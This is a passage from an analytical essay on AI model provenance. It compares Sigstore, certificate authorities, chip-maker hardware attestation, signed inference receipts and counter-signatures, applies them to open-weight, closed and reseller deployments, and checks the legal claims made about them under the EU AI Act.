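Neither arrangement yet provides quantum-resistant signatures, and public CAs don't offer them for code signing either. In early 2026, Sigstore reported a proposed timeline for adopting them but was still working out the design.

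### What users of Sigstore have found

The main study of how companies use Sigstore is *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, by Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026). They interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies for about 50 minutes each, between November 2023 and February 2024. Thirteen of the 17 worked at organisations that used Sigstore. Two analysts developed categories for the answers and agreed on 89% of them in a test on a fresh transcript.

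Eight participants praised its ease of use, and one said, "It really is just one command to sign something." Others liked not having to distribute keys, or liked that the certificates were short-lived. This is encouraging, since signatures from developers who manage their own keys often fail because a key has expired or nobody can find it.

Three participants named the log as an advantage, but six reported difficulties with it, mostly because it was public or because they needed to work offline. Eight used Rekor, three of them only in a pilot. Some companies needed to make more signatures than the public service allows a user in a given time. Participants complained that private instances had poor documentation and high running costs, and only two had deployed one successfully.

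Kalu and colleagues also noticed that hardly any participants talked about monitoring the logs, and only one listed the effort of doing so as a difficulty. The interviewers didn't set out to measure monitoring, so some companies may have done it without saying so. But the participants were experienced specialists, and if they rarely thought about monitoring, smaller developers probably thought about it even less.

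Kalu and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts close to Sigstore, and a follow-up survey produced only seven usable responses. One co-author, Torres-Arias, was among Sigstore's first five root keyholders. Kalu and colleagues say that the Sigstore contributor on their team took no part in designing the research or in the initial analysis. The interviews predate Rekor v2 and the newer monitoring tools, and they concern software, so they can't show how well Sigstore handles very large models.

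*A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used a larger and more recent source. It analysed about 3,900 problem reports and requests posted on GitHub about Sigstore and four other tools between November 2021 and November 2025. The number of reports fell substantially for most of the tools, perhaps because the tools improved, but people may simply have posted less. The remaining complaints were mainly about checking signatures, setting rules for which ones to accept, and fitting the tools into release systems, where problems persisted or grew.

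That pattern fits Sigstore's design, which frees the signer from looking after a key but still leaves the buyer to decide which identity, provider and instance to accept. A developer can make that decision easier by publishing the exact verification command with every model and stating the expected identity in large customers' contracts.

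## When the hardware maker's keys vouch for a deployment

A signature on a model's files doesn't show which model a server is running. Suppose a law firm buys answers from Example Lab's model through a cloud host. The host may have checked the lab's signature when it downloaded the weights, but it can load a cheaper model the next day, and the signature on the stored files will still be valid. Signed answers don't prove which model is running either if the host holds the key, as in Sharif's chain.

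Hardware attestation addresses this by involving the maker of the server's processor. The processor signs a statement of what software it is running, using a key that the host should not be able to access.

### How a chip vouches for software

The software has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers a similar mode, called confidential computing, on its recent graphics processors (GPUs). Attestation then takes five steps:

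1. The law firm's software sends the server a nonce, a random value that it has never used before.
2. The server already has a set of hashes called measurements. As it started up, each stage hashed the next piece of software before running it, beginning with the hardware.
3. The chip puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key. The nonce shows that the report is new.
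4. The server sends the report along with a chain of certificates that links the attestation key to the chip maker's root certificate, the trust anchor.
5. A verifier checks the certificates and the signature, asks whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

On Intel's chips, a component inside TDX generates the attestation key, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*. For NVIDIA's GPUs, a user of the company's developer forum set out much the same steps in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

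The expected values are the hard part. A match with them shows only that the server runs the software somebody listed, so the verifier needs to know who made the list and what it covers. Several companies contribute to the list for a typical AI server. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for example, makes the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software responsible for the container software, and requires them to register its hash before anyone releases production keys to the server.

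A program often loads the model's weights as data after it has started, in which case the measurements cover the program but not the model. To learn which model is running, the law firm needs a program that hashes the weights it loads and reports the correct hash, and somebody has to examine the program to check that it does.

### Four parties

| Party | In the example | What the law firm relies on it for |
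|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | Building the chip properly and certifying only genuine chips |
| Cloud host | The company that owns the servers | Keeping intruders away from the machines |
| Model developer | Example Lab | Publishing the correct hash of the weights |
| Verification service | The chip maker, another company or the law firm's own software | Comparing the report with the right expected values |

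*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Google, treats both the company that develops a service and the one that operates it as untrusted, because the hardware is meant to limit what they can do with users' data. This works best when neither company makes the chips or does the verification.

### A signed receipt for each answer

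The July 2026 version of Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) draft shows how to tie an output-signing key to a chip's report. The program generates the key pair inside the TEE and gives the public key to the hardware, which includes it in the signed report. Amazon's version of a TEE, Nitro Enclaves, has a field with enough room for the key. Intel's report has only 64 bytes to spare, so the program fills them with a hash of several items:

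```
64-byte field = SHA-512( label, platform, protocol version,
                         connection key, receipt-signing key,
                         nonce, optional further evidence )
```

The verifier recomputes this hash. If the host has substituted a signing key of its own, the result won't match.

The program then signs a receipt for every answer. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the chip's report. The program must not use the key for anything else, or someone might pass off another kind of signature as a receipt.

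This improves on an output signature whose key the host controls, because a host that rewrites the program to give false information about the model also changes the measurements. But the law firm benefits only if it, or someone it trusts, verifies the chip's report and knows what the measured program does.

Tsyrulnikov therefore calls a receipt evidence, "not an appraisal verdict". A receipt can have up to 18 fields, and the draft sorts them by how far anyone can confirm them:

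- Twelve rest on the program's word alone. They include the time, the model's name and version, and whether the program is running in production.
- Four can be compared with something the law firm may already have: its nonce, the request, the response and a known hash of the weights. A matching model hash shows that the program reported the right hash, which isn't proof that it loaded those weights.
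- Two, the measurements and the hash of the chip's report, mean something only after the verifier has obtained the report and checked it.

People could easily misread a receipt's production field, because a dishonest program can write "production" there. Tsyrulnikov therefore tells verifiers to give that value no weight and to use the field only to reject receipts marked "evaluation". An IETF working group had earlier dropped a similar field in which devices stated their own security level.

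The chip's report usually dates from when the program started, so a receipt doesn't prove when a particular answer was computed. The law firm can include its own nonce in the request to make sure the receipt is new, but an auditor who reads the receipt a year later didn't choose that nonce and can't draw the same conclusion.

For large models, a bigger gap is that the first version of AIR covers only the main processor. A server can issue valid receipts while its GPU runs unprotected, and the draft forbids presenting a receipt as evidence about the GPU. Demonstration software from Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, so far performs the full check only for Amazon's Nitro. On Intel's TDX, it treats receipts as an ordinary signed log, because the report named in the receipt isn't the one that vouches for the signing key.

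### Who holds the root

The law firm can run its own verifier, but it still needs the chip maker's root certificate. With GPUs, it depends on the maker for more than the certificate. NVIDIA runs one service that verifies reports, another that supplies the expected values and a third that checks whether a certificate is still valid. Intel offers a verifier that customers can run themselves, but according to Intel's documentation, it still gets the expected values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore decides what counts as a match, even when Intel's software makes the comparison.

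According to NVIDIA's documentation for its network switches, a root key certifies an intermediate key at headquarters, which certifies keys for the manufacturing sites, and those keys certify individual devices. Someone who misused a site's key could presumably certify a fake device. For a security chip in the same product line, NVIDIA doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else, so a customer can't replace NVIDIA's root with its own. The arrangements for GPUs may differ.

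NVIDIA also publishes models and signs them with its own keys. A customer who runs one of these models on NVIDIA's GPUs may therefore rely on NVIDIA to vouch for the weights, the chip, the expected values and the result of the check. There is no sign that NVIDIA has abused this position, and it would have a lot to lose if it did. But four successful checks that all depend on NVIDIA are much weaker evidence than four from independent companies. A report from an Intel or AMD processor in the same server would add evidence from a second company, though only about the software on that processor.

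Amazon's position is more awkward because it is both the host and the issuer. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the Nitro hypervisor, the software that divides an Amazon server into virtual machines, produces the report, and Amazon's own certificate authority vouches for the key that signed it. This can protect a customer's data from the customer's own staff or from an intruder in the customer's systems, but it is much less help to a customer who wants to know whether Amazon itself is honest.

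AWS also tells verifiers to turn off revocation-list checks when they validate these certificates. Verifiers have to rely on expiry dates instead, and the root certificate lasts 30 years.

An independent verification service would remove some of this overlap. Trzupek, who works at the certificate authority DigiCert, proposes in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* that DigiCert provide this service for hospital scanners that run diagnostic models. The scanner's maker and the AI company would supply the expected values, DigiCert would check the scanner against them, and a regulator would rely on the result. This is a sales talk, but the division of roles makes sense. Trzupek concedes that the industry still needs a standard format for the expected values of model weights, like the one it has for firmware. DigiCert would still have to trust the chip's maker.

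### When someone extracts the chip's key

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from current processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist this kind of physical attack.

That is a fair description of the products, but someone who has such a key can sign a report that describes any software at all. The host has the easiest physical access to a cloud server, and the report was supposed to show relying parties that the host is honest. Attestation therefore gives them better protection against remote intruders, or employees who can't get into the data centre, than against a host that is determined to cheat.

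Tsyrulnikov accepts that a hardware flaw invalidates everything a receipt shows about the TEE. The draft provides no way to revoke a compromised machine, so verifiers have to follow hardware makers' security notices and keep their own lists of acceptable hardware and firmware versions. Even a supporter of the technology, writing on the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), says that its record of vulnerabilities "grows every year".

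As a further precaution, relying parties can accept reports only from specific machines whose location they know, so that a key taken from a chip elsewhere is useless. They can also require evidence from two makers. At least one large company now says it does both.

### Services that open themselves to inspection

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services that process private data in protected hardware, and all three let outsiders inspect some of the evidence.

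| Service | Who runs the servers | Hardware roots | What outsiders can see | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | All the compiled software, as Apple promised in June 2026 | Researchers, through Apple's bounty programme |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | AMD, Google | Hashes of the software | NCC Group, a security firm |
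| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Meta | AMD, NVIDIA | A log of software images, kept by Cloudflare | Trail of Bits, NCC Group |

When Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it made the chips, ran the servers and wrote the software. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a move onto Google's servers, which divides these roles. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices trust only what it has approved. Google hosts the servers, and the chips come from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple and Google have open-sourced the software that runs the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

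For any component that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google therefore couldn't fake the whole chain, as InfoQ (2026) points out. Suppose each of two roots has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent:

```
either root is enough:   1 − 0.999^2 ≈ 0.2%
both roots required:     0.001^2     = 0.0001%
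```

The true benefit is probably smaller. A host with physical access to one chip in a server usually has access to the others too, so the failures aren't independent. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, which should make it harder to use a key from a machine outside the fleet. In June, Apple said the service's full protections would be phased in over the summer.

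Apple also promised researchers tools and access to live servers in a special research mode. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that Apple paid an outside researcher that sum in August 2026 for finding a flaw in the system. The payment is a good sign for outside inspection, but also a reminder that software can have serious flaws even when its measurements are as expected. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls over the system that provisions the servers, for the year to April 2026, and Apple (2026) publishes the report.

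Google does more of the checking itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the public summary of NCC Group's audit, explains how a phone checks whether it can trust a server. The phone has a built-in public key, and a Google key store holds the matching private key. The store uses that key only for servers with a pass from Borg Prime, the system that controls all the tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime verifies the hardware's report, so the phone relies on Google's check of that report.

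Anderson and colleagues conclude that users are well protected from a rogue employee, but that Google, "as a whole organization", could still choose to expose their data. They consider this unavoidable, because whoever builds an AI chip can design it to leak the data it processes, and Google builds its own. Users do have to trust some chip maker, but that company does not also have to run the service and verify the reports, as Apple's use of NVIDIA's GPUs shows. The audit took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based platform that part of the system runs on.

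Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) said that a future release would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. At the time, Google published only hashes of its software. The draft by Laurie and colleagues grades such disclosures from 1 to 5, and hashes alone wouldn't reach level 1, which requires the compiled program. Outsiders must be able to run the program at level 2, read its source code at level 3, and rebuild the program from the source at level 4. Level 5 requires a formal proof of the program's security.

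I would not treat level 3 as better than level 2. Outsiders can hash a published program and compare the hash with the chip's measurements, but source code that nobody can rebuild may not be what the server runs.

With Meta's service, the user's device does more of the checking. Before it connects, it compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies the third party as Cloudflare. If Cloudflare is honest and the check works, Meta can't secretly send one user's data to a server running software that isn't in the ledger.

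Before launch, the check had serious gaps. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Four of the eight show how a system can use attestation and still miss what matters:

- The software running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation.
- Nothing guaranteed that a report was fresh.
- The reports were not tied to Meta's own machines, so one from a genuine AMD chip elsewhere might have passed.
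- Outsiders could not rebuild the software images to see what was in them.

Meta addressed all 28 issues found in a pre-launch audit of WhatsApp's private inference system before releasing it, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026). Meta deserves credit for commissioning the audit. A buyer of a smaller company's "confidential AI" service should ask whether anyone has checked it for the same gaps.

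Google has also tried protected hardware for testing models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in August 2026 with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. The pilot tests a Gemini model inside Google's Confidential Space, which hides the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. Because Google both developed the model and hosts the test, the evaluators' assurance depends heavily on where the root of trust lies. Google Cloud classes some of its confidential computing as hardware-attested and some as software-attested, and evaluators should ask which kind they are getting.

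### Receipts that rest on a trusted issuer

A provider can also sign receipts without special hardware. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed object to each response from an existing AI service. The object links a hash of the customer's request to a hash of the answer. The customer's software gets the public key from the issuer's key set file and decides whether to trust that issuer.

Guan's main concern is "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer a well-known company's model. Guan cites an audit that found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. Almost 46% of the endpoints the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity. With AEX, a reseller that passed off a cheap model as the official one would need the official provider's signature on every answer.

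Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. If Hᵢ is the hash of the i-th piece together with its position, then

```
chain_i = SHA-256( chain_(i−1), H_i )
```

The chain starts from the hash of the request, and the provider signs the last value. If a reseller removes, changes or reorders a piece, the last value will differ. A middleman with a good reason to alter an answer, such as removing personal details, can sign a receipt for the change so the customer can see who made it.

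Guan says AEX doesn't prove which weights or hardware produced an answer, so it can't expose a provider that swaps the model. A customer who trusts the provider but not the reseller could reasonably choose AEX, which needs no new chips. However, Guan has tested only a prototype in a local simulation. A customer who doubts the provider needs evidence from hardware that the provider doesn't control. The two methods can also work together, because the program that signs AEX receipts can run inside a TEE.

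## Deciding which party holds which key

Any one of three issuers can vouch that a release key belongs to Example Lab: the Lab itself, a certificate authority (CA), or a login service such as Sigstore. The fourth issuer, a chip maker, vouches that a key belongs to a genuine chip, so a lab that runs servers may need a chip maker as well as the issuer it picks for its releases.

### Signing a claim and certifying the signer

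People who call for independent signing of AI models may want an outside party to sign the claims about a model, which requires knowledge of the model. Or they may want an outside party to certify the developer's key, which only requires checking the developer's identity.

| | The Lab certifies the signer | An outsider certifies the signer |
|---|---|---|
| The Lab signs the claim | The Lab can misstate the facts and its own keys | The Lab can still misstate the facts, and the outsider could certify an impostor |
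| An evaluator signs the claim | The Lab could invent the evaluator | The evaluator can misstate the facts, and the outsider could certify an impostor |

If the Lab vouches for its evaluator's key, it can invent an evaluator and sign good results itself. An outside evaluation therefore also needs an outside issuer to vouch for the evaluator's key.

With a developer-run issuer, only the Lab can produce a false attestation that passes every check. If the Lab hires a CA, it can still lie about its model, and the CA can also certify a stranger's key as the Lab's. If the buyer's software accepts k CAs, k + 1 organisations can produce a false attestation that passes. A CA helps protect the buyer against impostors, but not against a Lab that lies about its training data.

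It also helps to decide in advance which claims each signer may make. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* has a rule for this, written for engineering work by AI agents, under which a source of evidence may not decide what its own evidence proves. Someone else lists the properties that each source can establish, and then

```
claims that count = claims in the statement ∩ claims this signer may make
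```

Under such a rule, a buyer would accept a converter's statement about how it rounded the weights but not its statement about the training data. The strict version rejects an entire item if any part of it falls outside what the signer may vouch for. The paper also treats a claim as failed if two evaluators sign contradictory results for it, so that a passing result can't hide a failing one.

### Comparing the issuers

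| | Developer-run issuer | CA | Login service | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Its keys, staff and model | The Lab's legal name | That someone logged in to the Lab's account | The chip |
| Conflict of interest | It vouches for itself | The Lab pays it | The login provider may be a rival | It may also sell models |
| Who could cheat alone | The Lab | The Lab, or any accepted CA | The Lab, the login provider, or the service's own CA | The chip maker, or anyone who extracts a chip's key |
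| Cost to a small developer | Guarding a root key and getting it to buyers | A fee, paperwork and secure hardware | None | Servers with suitable chips |
| If the Lab closes | Nobody answers for the keys | The CA can still revoke an unexpired certificate | The public log remains | Checks work while the maker runs its services |
| Who answers for a false claim about the model | The Lab | The Lab | The Lab | The server's operator |

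Developers can fairly say they know more about their own models than any outsider does. This is a strong reason for the Lab to sign the claims, but a much weaker reason for it to certify its own key, because certifying a key takes no knowledge of the model. The Lab's advantages as an issuer are speed and independence from suppliers. These matter most inside its own data centres, where it may need thousands of keys a year and is also the main relying party.

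A certificate authority (CA) gives the buyer the signer's verified legal name, which the buyer needs in order to sue. However, a buyer with a contract already has the name, and someone who downloaded the model for free may have no claim to bring. The CA seems most useful in cases between these two, such as when a company gets a model through a reseller and wants to know who made it. Website CAs stay careful because browsers could stop trusting them, but CAs that vouch for model signers don't face a comparable threat yet.

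Login services are the only realistic choice for many small developers, but two of the main providers have a conflict of interest. Google makes Gemini, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft. Either could in principle sign a model in a competitor's name. This would be reckless because the false signature would appear in the public log, but a competing lab still has good reason to set up an alert for signatures in its name.

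Only the chip maker offers evidence about a running server without relying on the operator's claims. That evidence doesn't show whether the model is good or who trained it, so the chip maker can't replace the other key holders. Its position is also hard to challenge, because switching processors is much harder for a buyer than switching certificate authorities, which takes an afternoon.

### Governments, closures and lawsuits

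In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI wanted a weakened version of the phone's software, which the phone would accept only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped it after finding another way in, so the case never settled whether a court can force a company to sign.

A government could make a similar demand of an AI developer, for instance to give one customer an altered model. If the Lab holds the release key and certifies it, a single order to the Lab is enough. Adding a CA doesn't change this, because the Lab can still sign whatever the court tells it to, and the government then has a second company it could approach. A public log doesn't block the order but makes it hard to keep secret. To protect themselves from such an order, buyers would have to require signatures from two organisations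 in different countries.

If the Lab closes, its old signatures still verify, but someone else could get hold of its keys or its name and sign as the Lab. A liquidator might sell the signing keys along with the rest of the company. If nobody renews the Lab's web domain, a stranger can register it and then either publish a new key set file at the old address or receive email there and log in to Sigstore as the Lab's release manager. Buyers should therefore stop accepting new signatures from a developer once it has closed, which means somebody has to tell them about the closure.

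Records kept for years have a related weakness. Chueayen (2026) points out in *AI Attestation Receipts* that if someone steals a key, even receipts dated before the theft become doubtful, because the signed receipts alone can't show which ones are genuine. Chueayen suggests outside witnesses or a log of everything the signer issued, either of which would also outlive the signer.

In a liability dispute, a signature may help the Lab show that someone else altered a model after release. But if the Lab's own model causes the harm, the signature strengthens the evidence linking the Lab to it, and a claimant could quote a false signed statement about training data in court. CoSAI's claim that signing makes model producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" therefore can't be right in general. Sharif is more accurate in saying that a signed answer stops the provider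 from denying that it gave the answer, although a provider could still argue that someone stole the key.

The issuer's liability is separate and much narrower. A CA that gives a stranger a certificate in the Lab's name may be liable to people who relied on the certificate, although the industry's rules let it disclaim most of that liability for standard certificates. It is not liable for a false statement about the model, because it did not make the statement.

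### Counter-signatures

The most direct way to stop one organisation from cheating alone is to require a second signature. Suppose L is the Lab's list of file hashes and E is an evaluator's statement about its tests. The buyer's software applies this rule:

```
accept the model only if
    Verify(Lab's key, L, s1) = yes
    Verify(evaluator's key, E, s2) = yes
    E contains the hash of L
```

Without the third condition, the Lab could attach last year's good evaluation to this year's model.

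The two signers should get their certificates from different CAs, because a single CA could certify two false keys and satisfy the rule by itself. The evaluator should also sign a statement of its own findings that others can check, such as "We ran these tests on this hash and got these scores." If it only signed the Lab's list, buyers would have to guess what it meant to endorse.

Several people have proposed second signatures for AI, though mostly in early drafts. The Zoo Labs Foundation's *Model Attestation Protocol* (2025), a draft from a blockchain project, requires the organisation that trained the model to sign its attestation and lets independent auditors sign too. Because the auditors' signature is optional, a dishonest developer can leave it out, and a buyer can't infer much from its absence. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a framework of "issuing partners" for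 regulated industries, with three levels called Documented, Operational and Adversarial-ready. It covers how a company governs its AI agents, so a high level would be evidence about the company, not about a particular set of weights.

CoSAI has a more modest proposal that developers could adopt sooner. It wants model hubs to check each model's signature between upload and download, reject models whose signatures are invalid or incomplete, and add their own signed claims. Without needing to understand the model, a hub could sign a dated statement that it received these files with a valid signature from the Lab. The statement would help buyers after the Lab closes and make it harder to backdate a release. It wouldn't expose false claims by the Lab, because the hub can't detect them.

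Spoczynski and Melara warn that the time needed to check signatures grows with the number of signers, and a model can have dozens. This seems a minor problem, because each extra signature takes well under a millisecond to check. The slow part is hashing the weights, and a buyer who receives one final model does that once, however many parties have signed statements about it.

If an evaluator's signature is compulsory, the evaluator can hold up a release, including an urgent fix for a security flaw. The evaluator's closure or a dispute over fees would have the same effect. The Lab also normally chooses and pays the evaluator, which weakens the evaluator's independence even when nobody behaves badly. A sensible compromise is to let the Lab release a model with only its own signature and have buyers' software mark the model as unevaluated. A hobbyist could then run the model immediately, while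 a bank could wait for the evaluator to sign it.

### Trust lists and public roots

A counter-signature splits power over one model, while a sector trust list moves the choice of acceptable issuers from individual developers and buyers to an industry body. The body sets entry rules and publishes a signed list of the issuers that meet them, which everyone's software uses. C2PA already does this for the certificates used to sign images and video. Flores proposes a similar system, in which a separate registrar signs every AI provider's keys, but it lists the providers themselves rather than issuers.

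The main attraction of a shared list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs) is that one organisation can remove a bad CA for everybody, as browser makers do for websites. Small buyers benefit most, because they would otherwise have to follow news about CAs themselves. The body that keeps the list can cheat by adding a false entry, but if all users get the same public list, others may notice. A greater risk is that the largest members write entry rules that only they can afford to meet. To protect open developers, the body should accept free login certificates for low-risk uses and require expensive assessments only for the rest.

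A government body would issue the certificates under a publicly run root. It could serve hobbyists for free, it would be unlikely to go bankrupt, and it could fine people who lie to it. But the government may itself want false certificates. In 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate, which let the state intercept traffic to sites such as Google and Facebook. Browser makers blocked the certificate. A government that ran the root for AI models could certify a false key for Example Lab, or refuse to certify developers it disliked.

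Defenders of a public root could answer that a public log would expose false certificates and that buyers could accept other roots. Both safeguards would help, but once buyers accept other roots, the public root is just one issuer on the list of those they accept, which suggests building that list first.

The EU already has something between the two for electronic documents and data. Under its eIDAS regulation, member states supervise "qualified" trust service providers and publish lists of them. These providers can certify a company's electronic seal, the corporate counterpart of a signature. A seal can cover any electronic data, so an AI developer could seal its list of hashes. If the seal is qualified, courts presume that the data is intact and came from the named company. If a qualified provider causes damage by breaking the regulation's rules, it is presumed to be at fault unless it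 proves otherwise, which protects buyers much better than most code-signing certificates do. The presumptions about the seal concern the list's origin, so they don't help a buyer prove that a claim about training data is false.

### Testing Sharif's legal claims

A developer might adopt Sharif's chain of attestations in the hope of complying with the EU AI Act. Sharif matches the chain to Articles 12, 13, 15 and 50, but the match is loose for most of them. Articles 12, 13 and 15 cover only "high-risk" systems, such as remote face recognition, and apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

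Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Sharif offers the whole chain as evidence of this logging, but a statement about training data isn't a log of a system in operation. The signed outputs are more like logs, since each has a time and a serial number. But for remote biometric identification, the logs must also include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sharif's output record contains only a hash of the input, and nobody can recover a photograph from its hash.

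For Article 13, Sharif points to the training-data attestation, which documents sources and licences. The article covers instructions for organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which doesn't mention licences, these instructions must include information about training data only "when appropriate", but must always include the provider's identity and contact details. A certificate with a checked legal name would support that requirement better than a hash of 15 million documents.

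The best fit is the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Sharif argues that signed outputs protect the integrity of answers, and they do reveal changes made after an answer leaves the server. But a provider that secretly swaps its own model is not an unauthorised third party, so this rule doesn't address that fraud, which worries many customers. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against tampering with pre-trained components, and a signature on the weights helps detect some of that tampering. This is a better argument for signing, and Sharif misses it.

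Article 50 is the poorest match. Sharif labels it "AI system identification" and argues that signed outputs identify the specific model. The European Commission's *Article 50* instead requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are artificial. Providers needn't disclose which model made them. Sharif's signature is also sent in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends alongside an answer, so it is lost when someone copies the answer into an email.

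None of the four articles requires a signature on training data or weights, or determines who must hold a key. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, and a remote service falls under it only if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Sharif's further claim that models deployed as services are products under the Act is therefore too broad.

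### The code that does mention keys

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) contains the nearest thing to a legal rule about signing keys. Working groups chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann drafted it to help companies comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Companies that sign up to it agree to add digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Including the model's name and version is optional.

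The code commits companies to use their signing certificates securely and keep the private keys confidential. They may hire another firm to do the marking, but they remain responsible for it. The code does not specify who holds the key or who issues the certificate. This approach seems reasonable for regulators to copy, because a rule that names the key holder could become outdated within a few years.

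It also includes a rule for closures, which is rare. A company that shuts down its own detection tool without replacing it must give the tool to the authorities so that they can still identify old content. The company doesn't have to hand over its signing keys, which is fortunate because an authority with the keys could sign new content in the company's name.

In practice, the code may favour one group of issuers. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, argues that only C2PA's format meets the code's requirement for signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it. IPTC isn't neutral, since it keeps a list of verified news publishers for use with that format. If IPTC is right, companies will want certificates from the CAs on C2PA's trust list, because other software will recognise them. The code's signatories already include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI,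 according to the European Commission. The duties behind the code took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### A laboratory that releases open weights

Suppose Example Lab is a small company that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

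| What the key signs | Who holds the key | Who vouches for the holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file hashes and the statement about training data | The Lab's release system | Sigstore's public service | Only the Lab knows the facts, and signing is free and leaves a public record |
| Test results | An outside evaluator | A CA | The Lab has a motive to publish only good scores |
| A dated record that the files arrived with a valid signature | The model hub | The hub's own root | The record outlives the Lab |
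| A quantised copy | Whoever made the copy | Sigstore's public service | The Lab never saw the conversion |

The Lab could add a CA's certificate if large companies ask for one, since the same files can have more than one signature. It should not publish a key for signing the model's outputs, because everyone who downloaded the model would have that key and could sign anything with it. For this reason, the code of practice makes an exception where a model runs on the user's own machine and the key can't be protected.

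If the Lab can set up only one of these arrangements, it should sign the file hashes, because nobody can reconstruct later what the Lab meant to release. A buyer can still commission new tests or a new conversion later.

### A laboratory that serves a closed model

Now suppose the Lab keeps its weights secret and sells answers to a law firm through servers that a cloud company runs.

| What the key signs | Who holds the key | Who vouches for the holder | Reason |
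|---|---|---|---|
| The hash of the weights | The Lab | The Lab's own root, which the contract identifies | The firm knows the Lab and can't get the files anyway |
| Receipts for answers | A protected program on the server | A chip maker that doesn't run the servers | The host can't easily reach the key |
| The list of approved server software | An outside reviewer | A CA | Otherwise the Lab decides what counts as a match |
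| Test results for the same hash | An evaluator | A CA other than the reviewer's | The firm can't examine the weights itself |
| Labels on images and audio | The Lab | A CA on C2PA's trust list | Other companies' software has to recognise them |

The outside reviewer matters more here than the choice of CA. The Lab writes the program that signs the receipts, and the chip would attest to that program even if the program reported the wrong model's hash. Only someone who has read the code and compared it with the chip's measurements can catch this.

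The law firm should check the chip's reports itself or pay another company to do so, rather than rely on a verifier that the Lab or the cloud company runs. For routine work, this may cost more than the risk justifies, and the firm could settle for signed answers and a contract, which protect it against dishonest middlemen but not against the Lab.

### A hospital that buys through a reseller

In the hardest case, a medical software firm fine-tunes Example Lab's open model, a contractor quantises the result, and a reseller sells it to a hospital under the reseller's own brand.

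| What the key signs | Who holds the key | Who vouches for the holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | Example Lab | Sigstore's public service | It made them |
| The fine-tuned weights, the medical data used and the hash of the original | The medical software firm | A CA | The hospital needs a legal name for a firm it has no contract with |
| The quantised file and every input to the conversion | The contractor | A CA | It ran the conversion |
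| A matching result from a repeat conversion | An independent party | A different CA | The contractor could have inserted a backdoor |
| Test results for the quantised file | A clinical evaluator | A CA that none of the sellers chose | Rounding can change how a model behaves |
| The complete package | The reseller | A CA, with the exact legal name in the contract | It is the company the hospital can sue |
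| The list of models allowed to run | The hospital | The hospital's own root | The hospital decides what its machines run |

The reseller would probably prefer to replace all the earlier signatures with its own. The hospital should refuse, because the reseller knows little about the training data or the conversion. Instead, the hospital should ask the reseller to include the original signed statements in its package, then decide which claims to accept from each signer. The hospital would then rely on the reseller's signature for the contents of the package but not for the medical data.

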